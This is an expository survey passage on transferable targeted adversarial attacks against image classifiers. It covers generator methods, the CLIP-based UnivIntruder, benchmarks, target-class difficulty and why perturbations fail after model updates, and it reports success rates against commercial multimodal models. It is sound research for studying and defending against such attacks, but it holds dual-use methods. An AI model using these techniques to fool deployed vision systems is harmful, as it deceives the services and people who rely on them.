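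One suggestion is that TTP needs a large perturbation budget because it draws recognisable patterns of the target. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) reports a result consistent with this for a version of the logit attack that refines the finished perturbation. This version equalled TTP at a budget of 16/255 and beat it at 8/255, by 44.8% to 38.6%. The comparison isn't a clean test of the explanation, because the logit attack takes 300 steps on each picture while a TTP generator makes one pass, and that difference could also matter more when the budget is small.

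### Giving the generator a phrase or an example picture

Training one generator per class takes a lot of compute when there are hundreds of classes. Fang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, built a single generator, CGNC, that handles many classes. It receives the picture and CLIP's text embedding of a phrase such as "a photo of a sea lion". The generator mixes a compressed version of this embedding into its early layers. Its later layers receive the full version through cross-attention, which lets a network draw on a second input while it processes the first.

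In CGNC, the phrase only specifies the generator's target class. The generator trains with ordinary cross-entropy loss on the surrogate, so the surrogate's decision boundary still determines which images are classified as sea lions. In that respect, CGNC depends more on the boundary than TTP does.

Fang and colleagues tested eight target classes on 1,000 pictures, with perturbations limited to 16/255. With ResNet-152 as the source model, CGNC's targeted success rate was 85.7% on DenseNet-121, 63.4% on VGG-16 and 53.4% on Inception v3. The rates for C-GSP, an earlier multi-class generator that receives only a class number, were 64.2%, 45.9% and 37.7%. After extra training for one class at a time, CGNC reached 91.1% on DenseNet-121, compared with 83.0% for TTP.

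There is little evidence that the meaning in CLIP's text embeddings makes the attack more successful. When the researchers removed the cross-attention layers, the success rate fell from 62.2% to 54.3% on GoogLeNet and from 63.4% to 56.6% on VGG-16. Also replacing the text embeddings with bare class labels lowered it by another 3.2 percentage points on GoogLeNet but only 0.1 on VGG-16. The researchers did not test bare labels with cross-attention, so the larger gain from cross-attention could come from better use of the text or from a more capable generator.

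AIM uses a picture where CGNC uses a phrase. Li, Ma and Jiang (2025), in *AIM*, gave the generator a randomly chosen photograph of the target class as a guide. At several layers, small learned filters read the guide and compute a scale α and a shift β, which change the generator's internal features f into

(1 + α) · f + β

The training loss has two parts. The first pulls the perturbed picture's logits on the surrogate towards the guide's and penalises them if they stay too close to the clean picture's. The second makes the perturbed picture's features in a middle layer more similar to the guide's and less similar to the clean picture's. Li and colleagues added the second part because logits are closely tied to the surrogate's decision boundary.

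In a later comparison, AIM scored 51.6% on VGG-16 but only 15.7% on Inception v3, below TTP on both. One randomly chosen photograph may describe a class poorly, since it also contains a background, a viewpoint and a particular example of the object. GAKer, a related generator, also takes an example picture of the target and is meant to work even for classes it wasn't trained on.

### Features from the victim's training data

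If models share features because they learned from similar data, an attacker could look for those features in the data itself. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* describes CleanSheet, which does this by training several surrogates with different designs on the victim's training set and searching for one universal perturbation that works on all of them. A pattern that only one surrogate has learned contributes little, so the search favours patterns that any model trained on the data is likely to learn.

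On ImageNet, with the paper's default perturbation budget of 32/255, CleanSheet achieved success rates of 63.0% on ResNets and 66.8% on VGG networks, but only 24.7% on ViT and 27.6% on Swin transformers. Its surrogates were all small convolutional networks. So even with the victim's training data, the perturbation the attack finds depends on the surrogates' architectures. The attack also requires that data, which outsiders often don't have.

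### UnivIntruder: the target as a direction in CLIP

UnivIntruder, the method in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, builds a universal perturbation without access to the victim model or its training data. The attacker uses CLIP, a public set of images, and the list of labels the victim can output. For the ImageNet experiments, the researchers removed every ImageNet class from the public set.

Call CLIP's image encoder I and its text encoder T. Take a public picture x with the name y, for example "dog", and let A be a random transformation such as a small rotation. The perturbation moves the picture's embedding by

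d = I(A(x + δ)) − I(x)

This is the image direction. The matching text direction leads from the picture's own name to the name of the target class t:

dₜ = T(t) − T(y)

Every other label n that the victim can output also has a text direction, dₙ = T(n) − T(y). The attack compares directions by their cosine similarity, which falls from 1 to 0 at a right angle and to −1 for opposite directions. It then minimises

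−log [ exp(cos(d, dₜ)) / (exp(cos(d, dₜ)) + Σ exp(cos(d, dₙ))) ]

The loss falls when the image direction turns towards the target's text direction and away from the others.

This example uses two-dimensional embeddings, though real CLIP embeddings have hundreds of dimensions. The text embeddings are (1, 1) for "dog", (1, 2) for "bicycle" and (2, 1) for "cat". For a dog picture with "bicycle" as the target, dₜ = (0, 1), and the direction for "cat" is (1, 0). The clean picture's embedding is (2, 1), and a first perturbation moves it to (2.6, 1.8). The image direction is then (0.6, 0.8), with a cosine of 0.8 for "bicycle" and 0.6 for "cat". The perturbation moves the picture toward "bicycle" but nearly as far toward "cat", and the loss is 0.60.

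If the attack turns the image direction to (0, 1), its cosines with "bicycle" and "cat" become 1 and 0, and the loss falls to 0.31. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.22 at (−0.71, 0.71), where the cosines are 0.71 and −0.71. This direction points less directly at "bicycle" but better separates bicycles from cats. With hundreds of other classes, the loss is similarly lower when the image direction sets the target apart from all of them.

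The formula also avoids the weakness of ordinary cross-entropy, which stalls the attack once the surrogate gives the target a probability near 1. Cosines can't exceed 1, so with 999 other classes the target's share inside the logarithm, pₜ, never rises above about 0.7%. The factor 1 − pₜ therefore stays close to 1.

### Why differences and random transformations help

The public pictures may have a quirk that the victim's pictures lack, such as a blue tint. Suppose the tint adds (0, 2) to every image embedding. The clean dog picture moves from (2, 1) to (2, 3), and its cosine with the embedding of "bicycle" rises from 0.80 to 0.99 before any perturbation. The first perturbation then moves it to (2.6, 3.8), and the cosine is still 0.99. In an attack that compared these raw embeddings, the perturbation would seem to have almost no effect. But the difference between the clean and perturbed embeddings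 is still (0.6, 0.8), as it was without the tint.

In a real encoder, the tint would not add exactly the same amount to both embeddings, so subtracting one from the other would only partly remove it. Differences should therefore help most when the public pictures have a strong bias. The researchers found that using differences became more important as the public dataset got smaller.

The random transformations make δ less dependent on exactly how its pixels line up with CLIP's internal filters, which will line up differently in another model. UnivIntruder rotates, shifts, rescales and sometimes mirrors the perturbed picture, and covers three random rectangles of it. A pattern that depends on exact alignment works for one version of the picture and fails for the next, so its contributions tend to cancel over many steps. Covering the rectangles has a similar effect on patterns that rely on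 one small area.

The researchers removed each part in turn. The table shows targeted success on several families of victims.

| Dataset and victims | Full method | Raw embeddings instead of differences | No other classes in the loss | No transformations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 98.5% | 98.4% | 81.4% | 49.6% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 95.3% | 90.1% | 71.3% | 40.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 77.6% | 66.8% | 20.4% | 2.4% |
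| ImageNet, VGG | 65.8% | 45.1% | 16.3% | 0.4% |
| ImageNet, ViT | 63.5% | 48.7% | 13.6% | 6.5% |

On ImageNet, the transformations matter most and the differences matter least. Without transformations, the attack still aimed at the target's name and away from 999 others, but it reached only 2.4% on ResNets. So writing the target's meaning into the loss is not enough to produce features that other models share. The attack also has to rule out patterns that work only on the surrogate.

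### UnivIntruder's results

With its default budget of 32/255, UnivIntruder averaged 96.5% targeted success on CIFAR-10, 94.5% on CIFAR-100 and more than 85% on Caltech-101, a set of object photographs. On ImageNet it averaged 67.1%, or 95.4% counting cases where the target was among the victim model's five most likely classes. The tests covered 85 pretrained models, but the main results used only one target class per dataset. Five other targets on CIFAR-10 gave averages between 90% and 98%.

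These budgets are large. On CIFAR-10, the success rate fell from 96.3% at 32/255 to 92.9% at 24/255 and 71.1% at 16/255. Ten volunteers who knew the field could usually see the perturbation at 32/255, although they called only a third of those pictures abnormal. At 16/255, they saw no perturbation in 64.5% of pictures.

The paper also compares UnivIntruder with other methods on ImageNet. The averages cover seven families of victims.

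| Method | Surrogate | ResNet | VGG | ViT | Swin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit loss | ResNet-50 | 46.1% | 27.0% | 6.8% | 4.9% | 28.2% |
| CleanSheet | several small networks | 63.0% | 66.8% | 24.7% | 27.6% | 52.9% |
| CGNC | ResNet-50 | 80.9% | 80.8% | 27.5% | 49.1% | 66.9% |
| CGNC | CLIP | 22.1% | 33.9% | 60.7% | 10.7% | 28.2% |
| UnivIntruder | CLIP | 77.2% | 65.8% | 63.4% | 40.8% | 69.7% |

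UnivIntruder's average is barely above CGNC's when CGNC uses a ResNet-50 surrogate trained on ImageNet. Its main advantage is that it needs no model trained on the victim's data. With CLIP as the surrogate, CGNC did well only on ViT, the same family as this CLIP version's image encoder, while UnivIntruder also did well on convolutional networks. UnivIntruder's average fell to 65.0% when ImageBind replaced CLIP and to 51.5% with SigLIP, two other models that embed pictures and text together.

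This result is striking for a universal perturbation, because the "sea lion" perturbations that Zhang and colleagues computed on ResNet-152, with a budget of only 10/255, almost never worked on other model families. UnivIntruder uses more than three times that budget, adds transformations, and relies on a surrogate trained on far more varied images, so we can't tell from these two experiments how much each change contributed.

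Further tests suggest that the attack uses the meaning of the labels. When the researchers reworded the labels, for example from "airplane" to "jet-powered aircraft", the success rate fell by less than five percentage points. The text approach worked poorly on a set of celebrity faces, where a name gives CLIP little information about a person's appearance. Replacing each name with four photographs raised the success rate above 90%.

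The researchers also submitted 100 perturbed pictures to several commercial services, with "hen" as the target and a budget of 16/255. They reported 80% success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 64% on GPT-4 and 54% on GPT-4o. These figures include answers that mentioned both the hen and the real object. The rates for answers that named only the hen were 52%, 34% and 16%. In another 24% of cases, GPT-4o mentioned both but identified the hen as an unnatural layer over the picture. On four image search services, between 53% and 84% of results showed the target or something related to it.

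Adversarially trained classifiers were much harder to fool. On 13 such models for CIFAR-10, success at 32/255 was between 15% and 30%.

### Where the methods stand in 2026

Each of these papers uses its own choice of competing methods, victim models and settings. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tests many of the methods under the same conditions, with 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures, a budget of 16/255 and, by default, ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The last column of the table averages its figures for seven undefended victims, excluding ResNet-50.

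| Method | What it changes | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2T | transformations of the picture | 80.5% | 79.4% | 41.5% | 84.3% | 77.6% |
| M3D | generator trained against two surrogates | 89.2% | 59.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| CFM | features inside the surrogate | 54.2% | 46.9% | 21.6% | 46.0% | 47.6% |
| TTP | generator that matches target photographs | 71.8% | 32.8% | 8.0% | 30.5% | 36.6% |
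| AIM | generator guided by one photograph | 51.6% | 15.7% | 12.2% | 24.6% | 28.7% |
| Logit loss | target's output score | 22.8% | 19.4% | 2.4% | 10.5% | 14.6% |
| FFT | features inside the surrogate | 11.5% | 6.3% | 1.9% | 7.4% | 9.2% |

Wang and colleagues warn against ranking different kinds of method directly, because an attacker can combine them. L2T nevertheless has the highest average, even though its designers developed it for untargeted attacks. It transforms the image before computing each gradient and has no separate description of the target class. Its result fits the UnivIntruder experiments, in which removing the transformations weakened the attack most.

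The benchmark paper also concludes that attacks on intermediate features consistently beat attacks on output scores, because different designs share more in their middle layers. Its figures support this only for CFM, which randomly mixes features of clean pictures into those of the perturbed picture. FFT, which strengthens the target's features in a middle layer and weakens those of the original class, did worse than the logit loss in the benchmark. Po+Trip, which the paper also counts as a feature attack, averaged 6.4%, but Zhao and colleagues describe its loss as a function of the logits. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, however, FFT averaged 65.3%, far above the 28.2% for the logit loss. Attacking intermediate features can therefore help, but the advantage depends on the method and the set-up.

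The logit loss's success rate can depend heavily on the set-up. From ResNet-50 to VGG-16 at 16/255, it was 62.7% in the original paper and 22.8% in the benchmark. Zhao and colleagues combined the loss with random resizing, which they had found essential, while the benchmark by default tests new loss functions with momentum alone. In the benchmark, the attack succeeded on only 57.2% of pictures even on ResNet-50, the model used to make the perturbations, so part of the shortfall arose before transfer.

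Targeted attacks still rarely succeed against victims with strong defences at this budget. None of the seven methods in the table made the benchmark's adversarially trained model output the target class for more than 0.2% of pictures.

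## Which target classes are easier to reach on another model?

A targeted perturbation succeeds on a new model only if it moves the picture out of its correct class and into one particular wrong class. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) measured how much harder the second part is in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. They took 100 ImageNet pictures that five networks all classified correctly, and gave each a target class far in meaning from the correct one. The perturbations were large, typically changing pixel values by about 23 on a scale of 0 to 255.

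Untargeted perturbations computed on one network made the other four mislabel 61% to 95% of the pictures. Targeted perturbations always made the network they were computed on output the target class, but the other networks did so for only 0% to 4% of the pictures. Making the perturbations larger didn't raise that rate.

The shapes of the networks' class regions suggest why. Liu and colleagues took a picture of an anemone fish and mapped how each network labelled it as they changed it in two directions, one of them VGG-16's gradient. The boundaries around the correct class lined up well across networks, so a change that moved the image out of that class in one network usually did so in the others. Just outside the boundary, the three ResNets agreed on the first wrong label, "orange", but further out the networks' labels differed. No network used more than 21 of its 1,000 labels anywhere on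 the map, so most target classes couldn't be reached by changing the image in those two directions.

Computing the perturbation on four networks at once raised targeted success on the fifth to between 11% and 46%, with somewhat larger perturbations.

### Most wrong answers are near misses

When an adversarial example transfers, the wrong label is usually one that the fooled network already ranked high for the clean picture, which suggests that such classes are easier to reach than lower-ranked ones. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) started from 19,025 pictures that seven networks all classified correctly, and used two attacks, one of them PGD with a budget of 38/255. This gave them 289,244 cases in which an example computed on one network fooled another. In 71.1% of these cases, the wrong label was among the five classes that the fooled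 network ranked highest for the clean picture.

The correct class takes one of those five places, so four wrong labels account for the 71.1%, an average of 17.8% each, compared with 0.03% for each of the other 995 classes. Many of these errors are also minor. When the original picture showed a dog or another canine, the wrong label was another canine in 84.6% of cases. For birds, the figure was 71.4%.

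An untargeted success rate is very weak evidence of whether an attacker could make a model label a photo of a spaniel as a fire engine. Targeted tests can also mislead if the target is the class the victim model already ranks second for that image, because almost any disturbance might produce that label.

For targeted attacks, there is less evidence that a close target helps. *Dual-Flow* (2025), which describes a multi-target attack, concludes that closeness in meaning raises success. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) compared successful and failed attacks on 12 multimodal models and found that, on all 12, the original and target pictures were more similar in CLIP's space when the attack succeeded. The differences were small, though, and sorting attacks by outcome can't show that similarity caused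 the success.

Some target classes are also harder to reach than others, whatever the starting picture. UnivIntruder adds the same perturbation to every picture, and on CIFAR-100 its success rate on VGG networks was 90.9% for "bicycle", 80.5% for "tiger" and only 26.5% for "road". *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* attributes this to classifiers recognising some classes by colour or by broad patterns across the picture, which a perturbation can't easily imitate.

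### When two models make the same mistake

Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, distinguished two kinds of transferred error. In a "same mistake", the victim gives the same wrong label as the surrogate, and in a "different mistake", it gives another wrong label. They counted only pictures that both models classified correctly before perturbation and that fooled the surrogate after it.

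On three datasets with ten classes each, when an attack transferred, the victim usually made the same mistake as the surrogate. The more often a victim was wrong, the more often it made the same mistake as the surrogate, with correlations above 0.99. But in one test, a single-step targeted attack led to different mistakes on about 20% of pictures, even though the two networks had the same design and starting weights and differed only in random details of training, such as the order of the pictures. Larger perturbations led the networks to make the same mistake more often, but didn't reduce how often they made different ones.

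Waseda and colleagues suggest that one perturbation can contain non-robust features of several classes. An altered picture of a cat might contain some features of "dog" and some of "frog", and two models might weigh them differently. To test this, they computed perturbations meant to make ResNet-18 output one random class and VGG-16 another. On CIFAR-10, both models output their intended classes for 95.4% of pictures.

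They then repeated the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, using either ResNet-18's target or VGG-16's target as the label. A new VGG-16 reached 53.9% accuracy on clean pictures when trained with ResNet-18's targets and 71.0% with VGG-16's, so the perturbations contained useful features of both classes. A new ResNet-18 reached 51.3% with ResNet-18's targets but only 10.2% with VGG-16's, no better than guessing. Features useful to one design may therefore be hard for another to learn.

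If this explanation is right, computing a perturbation on several models should favour the features they share. The researchers tested this with 5,000 pictures and VGG-16 as the victim. Adding DenseNet-121 to the original ResNet-18 surrogate raised the number of same mistakes from 426 to 842 and lowered the number of different mistakes from 250 to 216. But the number of pictures that failed to fool ResNet-18 itself rose from 414 to 1,988.

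A target class is harder to reach when many other classes look similar to it. In a test of targeted attacks built on ResNet-18, using a dataset of 100 aircraft models, VGG-16 chose the same wrong class as ResNet-18 in only 6% to 10% of the cases it got wrong. Random errors would match about 1% of the time. All the classes in this dataset look similar, so the perturbation has to distinguish the target from the others, even when the target is already close to the original image.

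### Reaching a class the surrogate doesn't have

The surrogates and victims discussed so far share the same labels. In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer ...?*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues used models with no labels in common. They grouped ImageNet classes into 30 broader ones, such as "lizard" and "snake", and trained the surrogates on 15 of them and the victims on the other 15.

If the surrogates have no "snake" class, an attacker who wants the victim to label an image "snake" has no "snake" score to raise on them. The attacker instead sends the victim clean pictures from each of the surrogates' classes and records the labels in a table called the class correspondence matrix. If the victim often labels lizards as snakes, the attacker can use "lizard" as a proxy and compute a perturbation towards it on the surrogates.

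The researchers compared two ways of doing this, both with a budget of 16/255. The first uses momentum to raise the proxy's output score. The second trains small extra classifiers on the surrogates' internal layers, then makes the features in those layers more like the proxy's and less like the clean image's. The table shows averages over six victims for some of the strongest correspondences in the easier of two tests.

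| Target | Proxy | Targeted success, output attack | Targeted success, feature attack | Any wrong label, feature attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier or retriever | Spaniel | 13.8% | 69.2% | 75.4% |
| Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 6.2% | 65.3% | 75.8% |
| Snake | Lizard | 12.3% | 56.5% | 69.8% |
| Beetle | Other insect | 8.1% | 32.0% | 68.0% |
| Beetle | Spider | 2.5% | 5.7% | 45.9% |
| Large vehicle | Boat | 1.1% | 2.1% | 59.9% |

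The feature attack reached some target classes more than half the time, even though the surrogates had never learned them. But a strong correspondence was not enough. The boat perturbations caused errors on 59.9% of pictures but almost never produced "large vehicle". In the harder test, where the two sets of classes had less in common, the best targeted rate was 44.8%.

Success also depended on the original picture, but the rates did not follow how close its class was in meaning to the target. When the target was "beetle", pictures of terriers had the highest success rate, 51%, even though butterflies were also among the starting classes. When the target was "snake", rates ranged from 32% for clothing to 84% for monkeys.

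A target class can be hard to reach even when both models have a class of that name. In a further test, the surrogates were ImageNet classifiers and the victim models recognised types of place. "Shoe shop" and "barn" are classes in both sets of models, but the feature attack succeeded for 80.8% of pictures when the target was "shoe shop" and only 20.9% when it was "barn". ImageNet has no "campsite" class, so the attack on that target used "mountain tent" as a proxy, and it succeeded for 59.5% of pictures.

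These results suggest that if a victim's owner removes or splits the target class, a perturbation may still produce whichever remaining label is associated with the same features. If the owner adds a class that resembles the target, the model may assign some of the pictures to the new class instead. Inkawhich and colleagues found that the correspondences depended mainly on the data and hardly changed with the victim's design, so a new architecture trained on the same classes might leave them largely intact, while new classes could change them. None of these experiments updated a model, but experiments with class-incremental learning test the idea more directly.

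Success is also harder to define when the other model uses a different list of labels. Liu and colleagues submitted their targeted examples to Clarifai, a commercial service with its own labels. For a picture of a dog sled with "rosehip" as the target, Clarifai returned labels including "cherry", "branch" and "fruit". Counting only exact matches would make this a failure, although the perturbation had clearly pushed the answer towards its target. The researchers judged that Clarifai's labels were close to the target for 18% of the examples computed on four networks and 2% of those computed on VGG-16 alone.

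### Adding an object that resembles the target

An attacker could put an object related to the target in the picture instead of hiding features of the target in a faint perturbation. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2026) calls such an object a carrier. It sits in the background, separate from the main subject, and gives the attack another region to alter. The paper's attack is "unrestricted", meaning it has no perturbation budget. An image generator redraws the picture while a classifier's gradient steers it towards the target class.

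The experiment paired 20 subjects, such as a particular dog or teapot, with 30 ImageNet target classes, and compared four conditions:

- no carrier
- a non-target carrier, which has a similar shape or function to the target, such as a minivan when the target is "ambulance"
- a hybrid carrier, which is the same kind of object with some of the target's features added
- a target carrier, which is the target itself, such as an actual ambulance

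ResNet-50 guided the attack, which was then tested on five other classifiers. The attack succeeded on one of these if the target was among the classifier's five most likely classes, a much easier standard than ranking it first. Without a carrier, ResNet-50 ranked the target first for 93.3% of pictures, but the success rate on the other five classifiers averaged only 2.2%.

The researchers added carriers in three ways. They pasted the subject onto a new background and then attacked the picture, redrew the background around the subject and then attacked, or attacked while redrawing. The last column of the table shows how often the target was in the victim models' top five before any attack, averaged over the three methods.

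| Carrier | Pasted | Redrawn, then attacked | Attacked while redrawing | Average | Before any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-target | 7.2% | 3.0% | 5.1% | 5.1% | 1.3% |
| Hybrid | 15.2% | 3.1% | 5.3% | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| Target | 34.2% | 52.1% | 55.1% | 47.1% | 35.9% |

Success rises as the carrier becomes more like the target. The hybrid condition stands out only in the pasted pictures, because the generator often failed to draw the requested features when it redrew a background. But with target carriers, most of the success was present before the attack, which added a net 11 percentage points on average.

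The attack still had an effect of its own. Jiang and colleagues also measured success only on pictures for which the victim model did not have the target in its top five before the attack. Averaged over non-target and target carriers, this success rate was between 16.7% and 26.2%, depending on the method.

The paper also derives a lower bound on transfer. It imagines an ideal classifier that judges a picture purely by its content. Let γ be this classifier's probability for the target minus its highest probability for any other class. Let κ be an upper limit on the average divergence between the ideal classifier's probabilities and those of real classifiers. The share of real classifiers that rank the target first is then at least

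1 − 2κ / γ²

With κ = 0.05 and γ = 0.5, the formula gives 60%. With γ = 0.3, it gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that more target-like carriers have a higher guaranteed rate, but they assume that such carriers never lower γ and that κ is the same for every kind of carrier. The first assumption is already much of the conclusion. The bound also requires γ to be positive, so it covers only pictures in which the ideal classifier already ranks the target first. When three people chose the main subject of each attacked picture, the majority picked the original subject in 5,398 of 5,400 cases. If the ideal classifier agreed with these majorities, γ would be negative for nearly every picture and the bound would not apply.

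### An adversarial example or a picture of the target?

If someone adds an ambulance to a photograph of a dog, a classifier that lists "ambulance" among its answers has made no mistake. The picture would not be an adversarial example under the usual definitions. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) requires an adversarial example to closely resemble ordinary data and the perturbation to be as small as possible. Liu and colleagues require the altered picture to keep its true label.

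Research on unrestricted attacks uses a looser standard. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025), the source of the no-carrier method, notes that this field also accepts attacks that draw objects of the target class into the picture. It adds that methods with very high transfer typically introduce strong visible features of the target class, and that two classifiers will naturally agree on a picture with clear evidence of that class.

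There is no sharp line between a perturbation that is a faint pattern and one that shows a whole ambulance. *Dual-Flow* rescaled its perturbations to the full range of pixel values and showed them to a classifier without the original pictures. The classifier often predicted the target class, which suggests that the perturbations contain real features of the target, though at normal strength a person may still see only the original object.

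Running the victim model on the same picture before the attack, as Jiang and colleagues did, would help to separate these cases. It would also help to ask people whether the target appears anywhere in the picture. Jiang and colleagues asked people only for the main subject, so a viewer could notice the ambulance and still answer "dog". The distinction matters for durability because a clearly visible ambulance should survive any update that leaves the model able to recognise ambulances.

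## Why does a perturbation stop working when the model changes?

A faint perturbation works by making thousands of tiny changes to pixel values. Each change helps the attack only if the model responds to that pixel in the direction the attacker expected, and updating the model can reverse some of those responses. In a linear model, we can calculate how many reversals an attack survives.

### Counting reversed weights

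Suppose a model has d inputs and chooses between the correct class and the target class. It computes a score w·x + b and outputs the target class if the score is above zero. Each weight wᵢ is either a or −a, where a > 0. The clean picture has a score of −m, so the perturbation has to raise the score by more than the margin m.

As in the earlier linear example, the attacker uses δ = ε · sign(w), which shifts the old model's score by εda. Now suppose the owner updates the model, the new weights still have size a, and a share p of them keep their old sign. The pixels with unchanged signs still add εa each, but the others now subtract εa:

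εa · pd − εa · (1 − p)d = εda(2p − 1)

A CIFAR-sized picture has d = 3,072. With ε = 8/255, a = 0.02 and m = 1, the shift on the old model is 1.93, nearly twice the shift required for the attack. The last column of the table is for a hypothetical set of test pictures whose margins are spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| Share of signs kept (p) | Shift on the updated model | Answer when the margin is 1 | Targeted success over many pictures |
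|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.93 | target class | 96% |
| 80% | 1.16 | target class | 58% |
| 70% | 0.77 | correct class | 39% |
| 50%, at random | about 0, give or take 0.035 | correct class | under 1% |

Reversing 30% of the signs removes 60% of the shift, because each reversed weight subtracts from the shift instead of adding to it. If each sign has an even chance of reversing, the contributions mostly cancel and the perturbation becomes harmless noise. It is as likely to lower the score as to raise it, and the shift has a standard deviation of εa√d, or 0.035. A larger budget would hardly help, since the standard deviation would reach the margin of 1 only at ε = 230/255.

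The attack survives if

2p − 1 > m / (εda)

The right-hand side is 0.52 here, so the updated model has to keep more than 76% of the signs. If the old shift had been ten times the margin, 56% would have been enough. This is one reason for an attacker to keep raising the target's score after the surrogate outputs the target class, as the logit loss does.

The effects of successive updates can add up. If each update reverses a random 10% of the signs, the shift shrinks by a fifth every time, from 1.93 to 1.54, 1.23 and then 0.99, so the attack fails at the third update. Retraining from scratch on the same data starts each model afresh instead of moving it further from the last one, so the tenth retrained model should be no harder to fool than the first.

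### The gap between adversarial and random noise

On the old model, the shift is √d times as large as the typical shift from random signs of the same strength, or 55 times in this example. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved this more generally in *Robustness of classifiers*. If the shortest perturbation that changes a linear classifier's answer has length r, noise in a random direction must have length roughly √d · r to change it. For the ImageNet pictures they used, √d is about 400.

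They also considered an attacker who can search for the best perturbation, but only within m randomly chosen dimensions. The required length is then about √(d/m) · r, so searching 1% of the dimensions reduces it to ten times the minimum. In tests on four networks, including VGG-19, with m between a quarter and a hundredth of d, the average length was within 10% of the value given by this formula.

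An update can therefore make an old perturbation no more effective than random noise without making the model robust. The updated model still has its own short adversarial perturbations, and an attacker who could search even a small part of the input space could find fairly short ones.

For deep networks, the theorem requires the boundary between each pair of classes to be nearly flat, and this requirement becomes stricter as m falls. Fawzi and colleagues drew cross-sections of three classifiers' boundaries and found them close to flat, except at corners where two boundaries meet. Their rough estimate of the curvature met the requirement for m as small as a thousandth of d, but the requirement is much stricter for a single random direction (m = 1).

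An outdated perturbation may also be less random than the formula assumes, because weights for neighbouring pixels may change sign together. If they change in blocks of 4 by 4 pixels across all three colours, the 3,072 weights behave like 64 independent ones, and the standard deviation rises from 0.035 to 0.24. This is still well below a margin of 1, but it could matter for pictures close to the boundary.

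### What target-class features can add

The formula doesn't include meaning, so the semantics of the target class help only to the extent that they raise p. For example, suppose the training data contain a common pattern of signs for "bicycle", and every model learns each sign correctly with 80% probability, independently of the others. A surrogate and a future model then agree on a sign if both are right or both are wrong, which happens 68% of the time. An attacker can do better by taking a majority vote among several surrogates, because their separate mistakes partly cancel.

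| What the attacker uses | Agreement with a future model (p) | Shift | Answer when the margin is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One surrogate | 68% | 0.69 | correct class |
| Three surrogates | 74% | 0.92 | correct class |
| Five surrogates | 77% | 1.02 | target class |
| The common pattern itself | 80% | 1.16 | target class |

This would explain why attacks computed on several models transfer better. It also sets a limit for all attacks. If future models learned only 70% of the common signs, even a perfect copy of the pattern would produce a shift of 0.77 and fail.

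Real models' mistakes are not independent. Surrogates with similar designs, such as CleanSheet's small convolutional networks, may make many of the same mistakes, so adding a fifth ResNet would help less than the table suggests.

### From weights to gradients

A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel, but its gradient plays the same role for small changes. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, used this to estimate how much a perturbation computed on a surrogate raises the victim's loss. If L is the length of the perturbation and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients, the increase is approximately

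L · ‖gradient of the victim's loss‖ · cos θ

The cosine is called gradient alignment. In the linear model with equal weights, it equals 2p − 1, so keeping 80% of the signs gives an alignment of 0.6.

Demontis and colleagues tested the idea on classifiers that told handwritten eights from nines. They trained surrogates and victims on separate sets of 5,900 pictures. When a surrogate's gradients were better aligned with the victim's, the perturbations computed on the two models were more similar, and transferred attacks came closer to the strength of direct attacks on the victim. Attacks from surrogates trained with a stronger penalty on complexity also transferred better on average, even when those surrogates had only a fifth of the training data. The researchers attribute this to the surrogates learning smoother functions that vary less from one training set to another. The main findings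 also held for classifiers that detect Android malware.

An update can also defeat a perturbation by shrinking the victim's gradient, even if the perturbation stays equally aligned with it. If the weights in the worked example shrink from 0.02 to 0.01 while the margin stays at 1, the shift is only 0.96 and the attack fails, although every sign is the same. The gradient's size matters relative to the margin, so halving all the weights and b would change no answers, because it would halve the margin as well.

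p is less informative when the weights differ in size. A reversed sign reduces the shift in proportion to the size of the new weight, so a few large weights can matter more than many small ones. Suppose 10% of the weights account for half of the total size. If all of these keep their signs and the rest keep theirs only half the time, p is 55%, but the shift is half its maximum, rather than the tenth it would be if all the weights were the same size.

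Curvature is a more serious problem. An iterated attack follows the surrogate's gradient through a series of points, and two models whose gradients agree at the clean picture may disagree further along the path. *TRS* (2021) derives a lower bound on targeted transfer that allows for this. It has the form

C − k · √(1 − S)

where S is the lowest cosine similarity between the two models' loss gradients for any input and label. When the gradients can change more quickly from one input to the next, C falls and k rises, so the guarantee gets weaker. C also falls as either model makes more errors on clean pictures. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) uses a version of this bound to study why slightly robust surrogates transfer well.

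The guarantee is hard to use for a real update because S is set by the worst-case input. If the gradients point in opposite directions at even one input, S is −1, however well they agree elsewhere. Low alignment also doesn't prove that a perturbation will fail. *TRS* points out that two boundaries can run very close together while the models' gradients are at right angles almost everywhere, for instance if both boundaries have many small wiggles. Low alignment reliably prevents transfer only if both models are also smooth.

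### New classes and forgotten ones

With only two classes, an attack that fails leaves the correct answer in place. With more classes, the target has to beat every rival. If w′ⱼ holds the updated model's weights for class j, and mⱼ is that class's lead over the target on the clean picture, a targeted attack succeeds only if

δ · (w′ₜ − w′ⱼ) > mⱼ for every class j other than t

A targeted perturbation works only if the target class scores higher than every other class, so each new class adds a score that the target must beat. Suppose a perturbation makes a model classify a picture of a dog as "bicycle", and the model's owner then adds the class "motorcycle". If the perturbation relies mainly on wheel-like patterns, and those patterns give "motorcycle" a higher score than "bicycle", the perturbation no longer produces the target label.

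| Class | Score on the clean picture | Score on the perturbed picture |
|---|---|---|
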